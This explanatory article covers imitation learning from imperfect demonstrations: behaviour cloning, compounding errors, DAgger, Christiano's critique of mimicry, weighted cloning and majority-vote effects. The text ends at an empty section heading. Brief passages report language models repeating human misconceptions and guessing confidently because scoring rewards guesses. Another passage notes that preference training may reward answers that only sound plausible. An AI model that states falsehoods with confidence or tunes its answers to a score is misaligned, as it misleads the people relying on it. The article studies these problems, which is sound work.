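# Learning from imperfect human demonstrations: when an agent should copy and when it should improve by its own exploration

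## What is a demonstration, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, is a way of training a machine by showing it how to do a task. Someone steers a robot arm to fold a towel, or drives a car fitted with cameras, while a computer records what happens. A learning program then learns from the recording. The approach suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily put into rules. It also reduces the trial and error the machine needs, which matters when errors are dangerous, such as driving off a cliff.

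Human demonstrations are rarely perfect. They contain slips, detours and hesitations, and a program that copies them closely will copy those too. The program could instead work out what the person was trying to do, or try other actions and keep whatever works better. Which approach makes sense depends largely on what is wrong with the demonstrations.

### Basic terms

A demonstration is a record of a person or program, called the demonstrator, doing a task. It usually lists the situations the demonstrator met and the actions it took. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", whatever its level of skill. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert as one or more "proficient agents", but acknowledges that real experts can be suboptimal.

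Suppose a learner, or agent, is making tea. At each step, it starts in a situation (cold water in the kettle), takes an action (switching the kettle on) and reaches a new situation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reward is the score for one step, perhaps minus one point for every minute and plus twenty for a good cup. The return is the total reward over the whole attempt. Many papers multiply later rewards by powers of a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …; with γ = 1 it is a plain sum.

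The value of a situation is the return an agent can expect from then on if it follows a given policy, so a boiling kettle has a higher value than an empty one. The advantage of an action is how much higher its expected return is than that of the policy's usual choice in that situation. If the policy always fills the kettle to the brim, pouring a single cupful has a positive advantage because less water boils sooner.

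Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning, fitting it to worked examples so that it predicts what the demonstrator did in each situation. The agent learns that this person puts the milk in last, but not why. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the method assumes the demonstrator acts optimally. Even with a perfect demonstrator, small copying errors can build up from step to step. Reinforcement learning, or RL, improves a policy by trying actions and favouring those that led to higher return. Offline RL improves the policy from recorded data alone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, says that imitation "fits demonstrated actions" while RL "optimizes outcomes through rewards".

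Inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour to infer the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue, such as a strong cup served soon. The agent can then train on that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe cloning as learning "how" an expert solves a task and inverse reinforcement learning as learning "why".

### The corridor and the door

A small example makes these terms exact. A man wants to get from a starting point to a goal in as few steps as possible. One route is a corridor that takes 10 steps. Another goes through a door one step from the start, in a different direction. The goal is three steps beyond the door, so this route takes 4 steps. The man always takes the corridor. If he found himself at the door, he would go back to the start and take the corridor, but if he found himself beyond the door, he would walk on to the goal. The agent has only recordings of him walking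 the corridor.

Each step has a reward of −1, with no discounting. Under the demonstrator's policy, the start has a value of −10. The door has a value of −11, because he would take one step back to the start and then ten along the corridor. The spot just beyond the door has a value of −2.

From the start, stepping to the door gives a reward of −1 and leads to a situation worth −11, for a total of −12. The usual choice gives −10, so stepping to the door has an advantage of −2. At the door, stepping through gives a reward of −1 and leads to a situation worth −2, for a total of −3. The usual choice there gives −11, so stepping through has an advantage of +8. The first step of the better route therefore counts as a mistake when measured against this man's habits. The calculation is correct, because someone who will turn back at the door wastes two steps by walking up to it.

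In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) tested a learning method in a world with a similar layout. It was a grid with a short path and a longer path to the goal, and with water that ended the attempt.

### Kinds of imperfection

Ignoring a door is one fault among several. They differ in whether somebody who simply collected more recordings would ever find them out.

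Random slips are the easiest errors to deal with. A hand shakes, or the man in the corridor takes an accidental step back. If the slips are independent, they scatter around the intended action, and after a thousand walks a backward step at the halfway point stands out as unusual. But *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) points out that when a disturbance can persist across all the time steps, the recordings no longer separate it from what the demonstrator meant to do. For example, a driver who steers left to counter a steady crosswind looks like one who prefers to steer left.

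Systematic mistakes get worse with more data, in a sense, because each new recording makes the habit look more deliberate. A robot experiment shows how they differ from random mistakes. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, trained four copies of one robot policy to move blocks, each on 100 successful demonstrations. In the four sets, 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained pauses and detours. Between the cleanest and most contaminated sets, the policy reproduced about 90% of the extra distance in the demonstrations but only about 45% of the extra jerk, a measure of how abruptly the acceleration changes. Copying smoothed out some of the shaking but preserved the detours. The time to finish rose from 25.3 to 32.6 seconds. The experiment covered one task and one type of policy, so the percentages may not hold for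 others, but the direction is what one would expect.

In the corridor, ten thousand walks would contain no visit to the door. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even an agent that knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly cannot infer the reward from it alone. Behaviour depends on a hidden reward and a hidden "planner", which turns a person's wants into actions, sensibly or not. For any reward, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. The man may want to be quick but plan badly, he may want the exercise and plan well, or he may even want to be slow but fail. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, so the agent needs an assumption about how people err that comes from outside the recordings. If that assumption is correct, according to *Human irrationality* (2021),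 the errors themselves carry information about the reward.

The same difficulty makes it hard to tell when the demonstrator's goal differs from the stated task. Perhaps a child is sleeping behind the door, so turning back was not a mistake. More recordings of walks in the same circumstances wouldn't settle this, but one from an afternoon when the child is out might. Even a flawless demonstrator leaves some doubt about the goal, since *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, notes that several reward functions can lead to the same best policy. In that case, seeing optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of settings removes the doubts that matter. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that it may not do so when the demonstrator's rationality is unknown.

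A demonstrator's limited skill and speed often have more to do with the equipment than with the person. *DexDirect* (2026) compares three ways of guiding a robot arm and hand, which yielded 481, 151 and 28 successful demonstrations from ten participants across five tasks, with the same time budget for each method. The weakest method produced no successful keyboard typing, partly because the robot's delayed response made a brief key press hard to execute. Someone who had only those recordings might conclude that the robot couldn't type. The participants probably understood the task, since in a separate comparison of teaching methods, *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), most failures on replay came from manipulation errors rather than from misunderstanding the goal. Delay alone can also make demonstrations much slower. When the Maniformer team added 200 milliseconds of delay to a simulated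 robot, the average time to reach a two-centimetre target rose from about 13 seconds to 26.

Recordings from faster people show more about what a task allows than additional recordings from the same people on the same equipment, which would show only how much those people vary. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the paths of cup-stacking demonstrations and changed only their timing, to match the pace of the fastest quarter. With a controller that kept within the robot's limits, the resulting policy stacked the cups in 3.50 seconds, compared with 6.02 for the default policy. Both succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, so much of the original slowness was unnecessary for the task.

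A demonstrator may also use information that the learner lacks. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a stylised case of a driver who hears car horns and a learner that has only cameras. Cars to the front, back and side are each present or absent with equal chance, and the right action depends on whether the number present is odd or even. The driver can tell which from the horns, so he scores 1 every time. A learner with all three camera views can count the cars and do equally well. Without the side camera, the other two views give no information about whether the number is odd or even, so every policy scores 0.5 on average.

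When demonstrations leave out a cue the robot needs, more demonstrations of the same kind don't help, and this holds outside toy cases. The Maniformer team placed a block outside a robot's view and asked operators to pick it up with the nearer hand. When operators reached for it directly, because they knew where it was, the trained policy chose the correct arm in 50% to 53% of trials, about the rate expected from guessing. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. The team concluded that a missing cue "cannot be compensated by more data". An engineer tidying up the demonstrations might have cut the leaning as a detour.

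*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that demonstrations do not determine what to imitate if the reward depends on hidden context and that context is distributed differently once the agent is deployed. An agent that receives the reward can still learn the optimal policy.

A demonstration can also be unsuitable because the demonstrator and the learner have different bodies. Maniformer uses geometric models of 25 two-armed robots to estimate that arms mounted on a table can point a tool in 80% of the tested downward directions just above the table, while humanoid robots can do so in 52%. A grasp from above that is easy for one robot, or for a person, may be impossible for another. The learner could determine this from its own geometry, without further demonstrations.

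Most large collections of demonstrations mix people of different ability. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) mentions one with over 60,000 recorded robot movements, some of them suboptimal. Demonstrations from different people can also contradict each other. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of two drivers who handle identical conditions differently. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people steer a simulated arm to fit a square nut onto a rod. Plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 78.7% of attempts after 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, but in only 52.7% after 300 from six operators of varying skill. The success rate of a version with a memory of earlier steps fell only from 84% to 78%.

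More data can reveal different kinds of behaviour, at least if the records show who did what, but it doesn't reveal which kind is good. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built data from six artificial demonstrators, each a different blend of a fully trained policy and a poor, early one. Given only which demonstrator had supplied each action, their program sorted good actions from bad with more than 99.9% accuracy when the six differed widely. But it could just as well get the labels backwards and rank the worst demonstrator first, since nothing in the data marks which behaviour is desirable. Asking an expert five questions was enough to determine which label was which, and a single question worked about as well.

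### Better than what?

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation is not generally meant to outdo the expert. When somebody says that an agent has outdone the expert, they could be comparing it with the average demonstration, the best single demonstration, the best demonstrator, or the best possible policy. These are different standards, and their order of difficulty can vary.

Suppose two people walk the corridor three times each and occasionally take a step back, which adds two steps to the walk. Anna takes 12 steps every time, while Ben takes 10, 16 and 16. An agent trained on all six walks averages 11 steps.

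| Yardstick | Steps to the goal | Agent averaging 11 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average demonstration | 13 | better |
| Best single demonstration (Ben's first) | 10 | worse |
| Best demonstrator (Anna, on average) | 12 | better |
| Best possible policy (through the door) | 4 | worse |

The average demonstration is the easiest standard for an agent to beat, and bad data lowers it. Adding three 20-step walks by a poor demonstrator raises the average from 13 steps to just over 15, which doubles the agent's lead although its own walking has not changed. A similar effect appears in published results. In one test by Pan and colleagues, with a simulated four-legged walker, the demonstrations scored 1,816 on average and the trained agent scored 5,932. However, a tenth of the data came from the fully trained policy, and an older method given only that tenth scored 5,542, so most of the gain over the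 average came from finding the good data.

Comparing the agent's average score with the best single demonstration is a stricter test, but a slightly unfair one, because that demonstration may have been lucky and the best score rises with the number of recorded attempts. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses this test and reports scores in video games and simulated robot tasks that were often more than double the best demonstration's. *Transcendence* (2024) and its successor *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) compare the agent's average with the best demonstrator's average, which seems the fairest of the three tests based on recorded demonstrations.

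All of this assumes an agreed score. The fast cup-stacking policy of Moon and colleagues succeeds no more often than the slow one but takes much less time, so whether it is better depends on whether speed is part of the score.

The best possible policy is usually unknown outside toy worlds, and an agent can do well on all the other measures while still having much room to improve. An agent that learned from Anna and Ben and dropped every backward step would need 10 steps each time. It would beat the average demonstration and the best demonstrator, and equal the best recorded walk. It would still take six more steps than necessary, but nobody could tell that from the recordings.

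## What does an agent learn if it only copies?

An agent trained by behaviour cloning on Anna's and Ben's walks would learn to take backward steps about as often as they did, because this method scores a policy only on how well it predicts the recorded actions.

Suppose the recordings contain N pairs of a situation s and an action a. The usual version of cloning looks for the policy π with the lowest log loss:

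L(π) = −(1/N) Σ ln π(a | s)

The loss is low when the policy gives a high probability to what the demonstrators did. Suppose people stepped back 10 of the 100 times they passed the corridor's halfway point, and the policy steps back there with probability q. The average loss at that point is −(0.1 ln q + 0.9 ln(1 − q)), which is lowest at q = 0.1. A policy that stepped back only 1% of the time would walk better, but its loss would be higher, at 0.47 instead of 0.33.

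In every recorded situation, minimising the log loss means repeating the recorded frequencies, as Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. With unlimited data, the loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the agent. This divergence is KL(P to Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), where P is the demonstrators' probability distribution over actions and Q is the agent's. It measures how far the two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. A perfect clone therefore makes each error exactly as often as the demonstrators did. An agent that always took the most common recorded action would avoid their rare slips, which is one way clones can outdo their demonstrators, but it would repeat any error they made more than half the time.

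*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures success by how close the agent's expected return comes to the demonstrator's, and states that the demonstrator "is not assumed to be optimal". If the demonstrator averages 60 points out of a possible 100, such a guarantee can at best ensure a return close to 60.

### How small errors grow

Real clones also make errors of their own, and these can cost far more than their frequency suggests. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a theorem from the year before. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over T steps. If a clone picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator visits, then

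J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

The square arises because the clone's first error puts it in a situation that the demonstrator never met, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to go wrong again. Rajaraman and colleagues give an informal derivation for the worst case, in which the clone never recovers. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the clone then loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. Multiplying each loss by its probability and summing over all t gives the expected number of lost steps.

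For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the clone has a 63% chance of making at least one error, and the sum comes to about 37 lost steps. If the clone lost only the steps on which it made errors, the expected loss would be one step. The theorem's limit is 100 lost steps, which is uninformative because there are only 100 steps to lose.

| Steps (T) | Error rate (ε) | Lost steps if each error costs one step | Lost steps if the clone never recovers | The theorem's limit (T²ε) |
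|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss.

Ross and colleagues saw the effect in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A simple program learned to predict a person's steering from the picture on the screen. When the program drove, it kept falling off the edge, and training it on more laps did not help. The person's laps were nearly all alike, so they held few examples of recovering from a bad position. By the same reasoning, a driver who sometimes drifted and recovered might have taught the program more than one who drove perfectly.

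In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often ended up pressed against an obstacle, and it had no example of what to do there.

This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is usually called covariate shift, and Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls it the main drawback of cloning. Language models face a version of it because they learn to continue human text but in use they continue their own. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes a "snowball effect" in which one early wrong word leads to a series of others.

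More recent theory is more favourable to cloning. Foster and colleagues studied agents that minimise the log loss and use the same rule at every time step, with demonstrators who always act the same way in the same situation. They bounded the probability that the agent departs from the demonstrator at least once in an attempt. A departure lowers performance by at most T, so for a given number of recordings the performance loss grows in proportion to T rather than T². This doesn't contradict the older theorem, which assumes a given error rate per step and doesn't cover how many recordings are needed to reach it.

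In tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clones worse relative to their demonstrators, once the scores were adjusted for length. But those demonstrators were trained programs, and two of the conditions are doubtful for people. One is that the agent must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy, which a learner with only a camera cannot do if the driver is reacting to car horns. The other is that the demonstrator must always act the same way in the same situation, and people do not always do so. For demonstrators who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove that growth with the square of T is sometimes unavoidable, although growth can be linear if errors are easy to recover from.

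### Asking the demonstrator again

If the recordings lack the situations the agent gets into, an obvious remedy is to collect them. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), does this in rounds. The agent first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then performs the task itself while the program records the situations it reaches, and the demonstrator says what they would have done in each. The program adds these answers to the earlier data, retrains the agent on everything, and starts the next round. In early rounds the demonstrator may take over some steps, so that a clumsy agent doesn't fill the data with situations that won't matter once it improves.

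With one lap of driving per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. The Mario agent learned to free itself from obstacles because by then it had been stuck against them and been shown the correct action.

The guarantee improves too:

J(agent) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that arise during this training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A backward step in the corridor adds two steps, so u is 2. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the middle term is then 2, compared with 100 for plain cloning. On a cliff road, one wrong turn can ruin every remaining step, so u is close to T and the bound is no better than the one for plain cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case, asking the demonstrator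 gives no advantage over plain cloning. DAgger helps when mistakes are recoverable and the demonstrator knows how to recover.

Both bounds still start from J(demonstrator). If a DAgger agent learning from the man who always takes the corridor strayed to the door during practice, it would ask him what to do, and he would tell it to turn back. The agent would learn his answer and go on taking 10 steps where 4 would do. Asking more questions would make it copy him more reliably, but DAgger doesn't check whether his answers are good.

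### When the closest copy is a failure

So far the agent has been able to do what the demonstrator does. In his essay *Against mimicry*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers what happens when it can't. He discusses a "copycat" machine that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Some people like this idea as a safety measure.

In his example, a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about 3 seconds on 95% of attempts, and on the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot cannot stack the blocks in 3 seconds, but it can stack them in 10, or knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

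Suppose the robot fails with probability f and otherwise stacks slowly. It matches the person only when both fail, which has probability 0.05 × f, so it matches most often if it always fails.

KL divergence, taken from the robot to the person, gives the same answer. It is 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0, for a robot that always fails. It is infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly, because the person has zero probability of doing so. Christiano also considers how hard it is to tell the robot from the person. An observer sees one attempt that is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. If the robot always fails, an observer who guesses "robot" whenever the pile falls would be right 97.5% of the time. If the robot stacks slowly, the observer could be right every time.

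| Measure | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the person | 5% | 0% |
| KL divergence, robot to person | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 | infinite |
| KL divergence, person to robot | infinite | infinite |
| Observer's best accuracy | 97.5% | 100% |

The third row shows the divergence that behaviour cloning minimises. It is infinite for anything this robot can do, because the person usually stacks quickly and the robot never does, so it cannot be used to choose between the robot's options. If the robot had the same tiny chance of a quick stack whatever it tried, the divergence would be finite, but the differences between options would then come from the person's failures, and a robot that otherwise always failed would have the lowest divergence.

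The person wants a slow, successful stack, which appears in none of the demonstrations. A measure that counted a slow stack as closer to a quick one than to a collapse would get this right. But someone would have to decide that success matters more than pace, and the recordings alone don't show that. The decision is easy for blocks but harder for something like a written explanation, which has no obvious scale of closeness.

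Christiano is less worried about people who are bad at a task, because the machine could copy a person who has help from other AI systems. In the blocks example, he thinks the robot should sensibly maximise something instead of trying to match the person's behaviour. It could infer the person's goal and pursue that, or a rater could score how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He calls this the only response that is well understood at present, but he would like to avoid some of the problems with maximising.

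His follow-up, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, changes the demonstrations instead. The person always completes the task, but tries to make it look like the machine's work. The machine tries to pass for the person, and a second program, the evaluator, learns to tell them apart. With the blocks, the person slows down because the evaluator would recognize a 3-second stack as his. The robot has to avoid collapses, because the person no longer fails. That leaves slow stacking, which the robot can copy.

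The scheme needs a way of doing the task that both the person and the machine can manage. Christiano points out that if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, together they cannot move at all. The person also has to understand what the evaluator detects, and running the procedure takes a lot of labour.

### False beliefs copied from human text

In their first stage of training, language models learn to copy human writing by predicting the next word in a large body of text. The demonstrators are the people who wrote that text, including those who were wrong.

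Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test whether language models repeat human misconceptions. Its 817 questions are ones that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror, and the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers "imitative falsehoods", meaning false statements that are likely given the training text. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

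Larger models mostly did worse. With the standard instructions, the smallest GPT-3 was truthful 37% of the time and the largest 20%. We would expect this if a better copy reproduces more of the original's errors, but there are two other possible explanations. More than half of the questions had been filtered to remove those the largest GPT-3 got right, which could have lowered its score. However, another family of models, which played no part in the filtering, showed the same trend. The larger models might also have had trouble with the wording, but when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones.

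The scoring exaggerates the decline somewhat, because "no comment" counts as truthful and the small models often gave answers with little content. The smallest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 14% of the time, compared with 18% for the largest, which also gave many more false answers.

Within months of these results, models with further training or tools did better, among them InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on people's preferences between answers, and WebGPT, which could search the web. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark team's update, reported that by January 2025 the most capable models were often the most truthful, and the strongest one tested was probably close to the human level. Models that had only learned to predict text no longer became less truthful with size, at least on multiple-choice questions. But they scored well below models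 of similar general ability that had received further training, which suggests that this training accounts for a good part of the improvement.

The multiple-choice scores should be read with some caution. TurnTrout (2025) reports in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark team responded with a two-answer version and found that models' scores on the two versions agreed closely. Even in the new version, the audit *judging by the cover* can tell true answers from false ones using surface cues such as length and the number of negations.

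Even if its training text contained no misconceptions, a copying model would be unreliable, because it would make errors that none of the writers made. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model fitted closely to entirely correct text will still produce falsehoods when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

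Kalai and colleagues report that later training has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but models still guess confidently. They attribute much of this to tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that training on people's preferences may also reward answers that merely sound plausible.

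## Can recorded demonstrations be sorted and combined into something better?

An agent that copies its demonstrators exactly repeats their errors, but their recordings often contain enough information for it to do better without any new trials. If ten people each make a mistake in a different place, the other nine show the right action at each of those places. Some recordings also show which actions went badly, and a person who does one half of a task poorly may do the other half well.

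### Outvoting individual errors

Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five such advisers, the majority is right 68.3% of the time.

If the advisers all learned from the same misleading textbook and always err together, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as any one of them. If they err independently but each is right only 40% of the time, voting makes matters worse, because the majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

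A cloned policy can produce the effect of a vote like this without a separate voting step. Programs that sample actions from a probability distribution usually have a setting called temperature, written τ. At a temperature of 1, the clone acts with the frequencies it learned. At lower temperatures, the program typically raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 at τ = 0.5, and 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. When τ is close to zero, the policy nearly always takes the most common action.

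*Transcendence* proves how sampling temperature affects an idealised clone with unlimited data. Several experts answer the same questions, and each answer earns a reward. At a temperature of 1, the clone's answers are an even mixture of the experts' answers, so its average reward equals the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best expert's. At a low enough temperature, the clone beats the best expert if always giving the experts' most common answer would also beat that expert.

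A single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random meets this condition, and so does a group whose members know different things. Suppose each question has ten possible answers, and three experts each know a different third of the questions and guess on the rest. Each expert alone is right 40% of the time. On any given question, the right answer gets (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 40% of the clone's probability, while each wrong answer gets under 7%. At a low temperature the clone is right every time, even though two of the three experts are guessing on any given question. If those two shared a false belief instead, the false answer would get 67% of the probability, and the clone would give it every time at a low temperature.

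To test the idea, the team trained small neural networks on chess games from the website Lichess. The networks saw each game only as a line of text listing the moves, with no board and no rules. One network learned from players rated up to 1000, one from players up to 1300, and one from players up to 1500. The team then rated the networks by having each play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

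At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. A player rated 1500 usually scores more than nine points in ten against one rated 1000. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The team's explanation is that weaker players make more varied mistakes. In common positions, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least among those rated up to 1500. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who blunders at random, whereas 1500-rated players seem to share gaps in their knowledge. The evidence is indirect because the team could measure this variation only in common positions, mainly in openings and endgames. The results could also reflect a limit on how well such a small network can play without the board position as input.

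Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. In the 1000 network's games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This would be expected if weak players mostly play sensibly but make serious blunders in different places. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, though that test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text. *Transcendence* states that these gains come from removing errors, and that they are not evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

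### Giving better actions more weight

A vote counts every recorded action equally, so it fails when most people get the same thing wrong. If something in the recordings indicates which actions were good, the agent can count those more heavily. Weighted cloning gives each recorded action a weight w and minimises

L(π) = −Σ w ln π(a | s) / Σ w

The cloned policy then reproduces the weighted frequency of each action. If each backward step at the corridor's halfway point has a weight of 0.11 and each forward step a weight of 1, the clone steps back there 1.2% of the time instead of 10%.

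The hard part is finding the weights. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, get them from retries. Someone steering a robot arm misses a spoon, backs off and tries again. A plain clone learns the miss along with the recovery. Cutting out the whole passage would lose the recovery, which is useful to an agent that will make misses of its own. Their method, ReTVL, tries to keep one and suppress the other:

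1. For each task, a person goes through 30 recordings and marks the moment at which each correction begins.
2. A model that reads images and text learns to estimate how far the task has got, on a scale from 0 to 1. Away from the retries, it learns from the time elapsed, so frame 50 of a successful 200-frame recording counts as 0.25. The last frame of a failed attempt counts as 0.
3. Around each retry, the model learns from comparisons. The moment of the retry should score lower than moments shortly before and shortly after it. If the better moment of a pair scores V₊ and the worse one V₋, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−(V₊ − V₋)/T)), where T is a constant. This is small only when V₊ is clearly higher. Pairs close to the mark count for more.
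4. The model scores a separate, larger set of demonstrations. For each short run of actions, the program takes the rise r in estimated progress and computes the weight (r − m + 2d)/4d, where m is the average rise and d is the standard deviation. It cuts off the result at 0 and 1.
5. The robot's policy trains by weighted cloning.

If the average rise is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a run of actions with an average rise gets a weight of 0.5. A miss that lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.42 gets a weight of 0, and a recovery that raises it by 0.10 gets 0.9.

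Qin and colleagues tested the resulting policies on a real robot arm, with 20 trials for each task and method. For comparison, they also computed weights from a model trained only on elapsed progress.

| Task | Plain cloning | Weights from progress alone | Weights from ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
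| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

Over the four tasks, plain cloning succeeded 33 times out of 80 and ReTVL 64 times, a gap too large to be due to chance. ReTVL may have done better because it gave little weight to bad actions. Actions that people had labelled as bad got an average weight of 0.11 from ReTVL, compared with 0.54 from the progress model. A model trained to predict steady progress tends to miss brief setbacks.

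Plain cloning was a fairly weak baseline here because it also learned from failed attempts, and the team did not test cloning on the successful attempts alone. The method assumes that things get worse before a correction and better after it. A failed correction breaks this pattern, and so does a second try made just to see what happens.

Another possible signal is who gave the demonstration. The program by Pan and colleagues starts with a random guess at each demonstrator's share of good actions. It uses these guesses while learning to predict who supplied each action, which gives a probability that the action is good. It then recalculates each demonstrator's share and repeats the process. The program sorted the actions of six artificial demonstrators almost perfectly when their skill differed widely.

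The method needs demonstrators who differ. In a test with a simulated two-legged walker, when all six demonstrators were poor, with only 5% to 15% of their actions good, the program labelled 86% of the actions correctly. Labelling every action as bad would have done better, because about 90% of them were bad. Only 43% of the actions the program marked as good were actually good. Most of these errors disappeared only after the agent had run new trials of its own.

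Human operators can differ a good deal in how useful their demonstrations are. Mandlekar and colleagues divided the six people in their study into pairs by skill and trained on 100 demonstrations from each pair. On the task of fitting a nut onto a rod, plain cloning succeeded in 58.7% of attempts with the best pair's demonstrations and 22.0% with the worst pair's. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) repeated the comparison with 90 demonstrations from each group and a form of cloning that remembers earlier steps. Success rates were 61% and 42% for the nut. For moving a can into a bin they were 99% and 85%, but that difference could be due to chance, because each group had only three training runs and the results varied widely.

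Weaker operators' recordings can still be worth keeping. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the worst pair's 100 demonstrations of the nut task to the best pair's 100, the success rate of plain cloning fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, but that of the version with memory rose from 66.0% to 73.3%. The poor demonstrations therefore contained something useful, which filtering by operator would have discarded. Perhaps a policy that remembers earlier steps can distinguish a hesitant attempt from a smooth one, and so avoids mixing the two.

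A weight measures how good an action was but doesn't identify what was wrong with it. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weight with a short written critique. The method starts from a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger mixed set. For every recorded action, hand-written rules produce a critique that describes how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how the movement should change. A small language model learns to predict this critique from the situation and the action. The policy then learns to copy the expert, with an added penalty whenever its own action would make the critique of the expert's action less likely.

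In a simulated task of putting a lid on a box, the critique method raised success from 54.8% for cloning the expert set alone to 80.4%. In a task of pushing two blocks into place, it raised success from 34.4% to 47.2%. An older weighting method did about as well on the lid (82.0%) but succeeded in only 3.6% of attempts on the blocks, where several ways of doing the task are equally good. The critiques also helped when only a third of the "expert" samples were genuine, raising success on the lid from 50.0% for cloning to 71.3%.

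Most of the benefit seems to come from what the people who wrote the rules knew about the task. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the critiques among the actions, success on the lid task fell to 55.6%, about the same as without any critiques. Category labels with the same information worked as well as sentences on that task, but not on the blocks task. Critiques written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, led to 55.2% success, and its advice on movement agreed with the rules only 19% of the time. Newer models may give better advice, but the experiments did not include them.

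### Joining parts of different attempts

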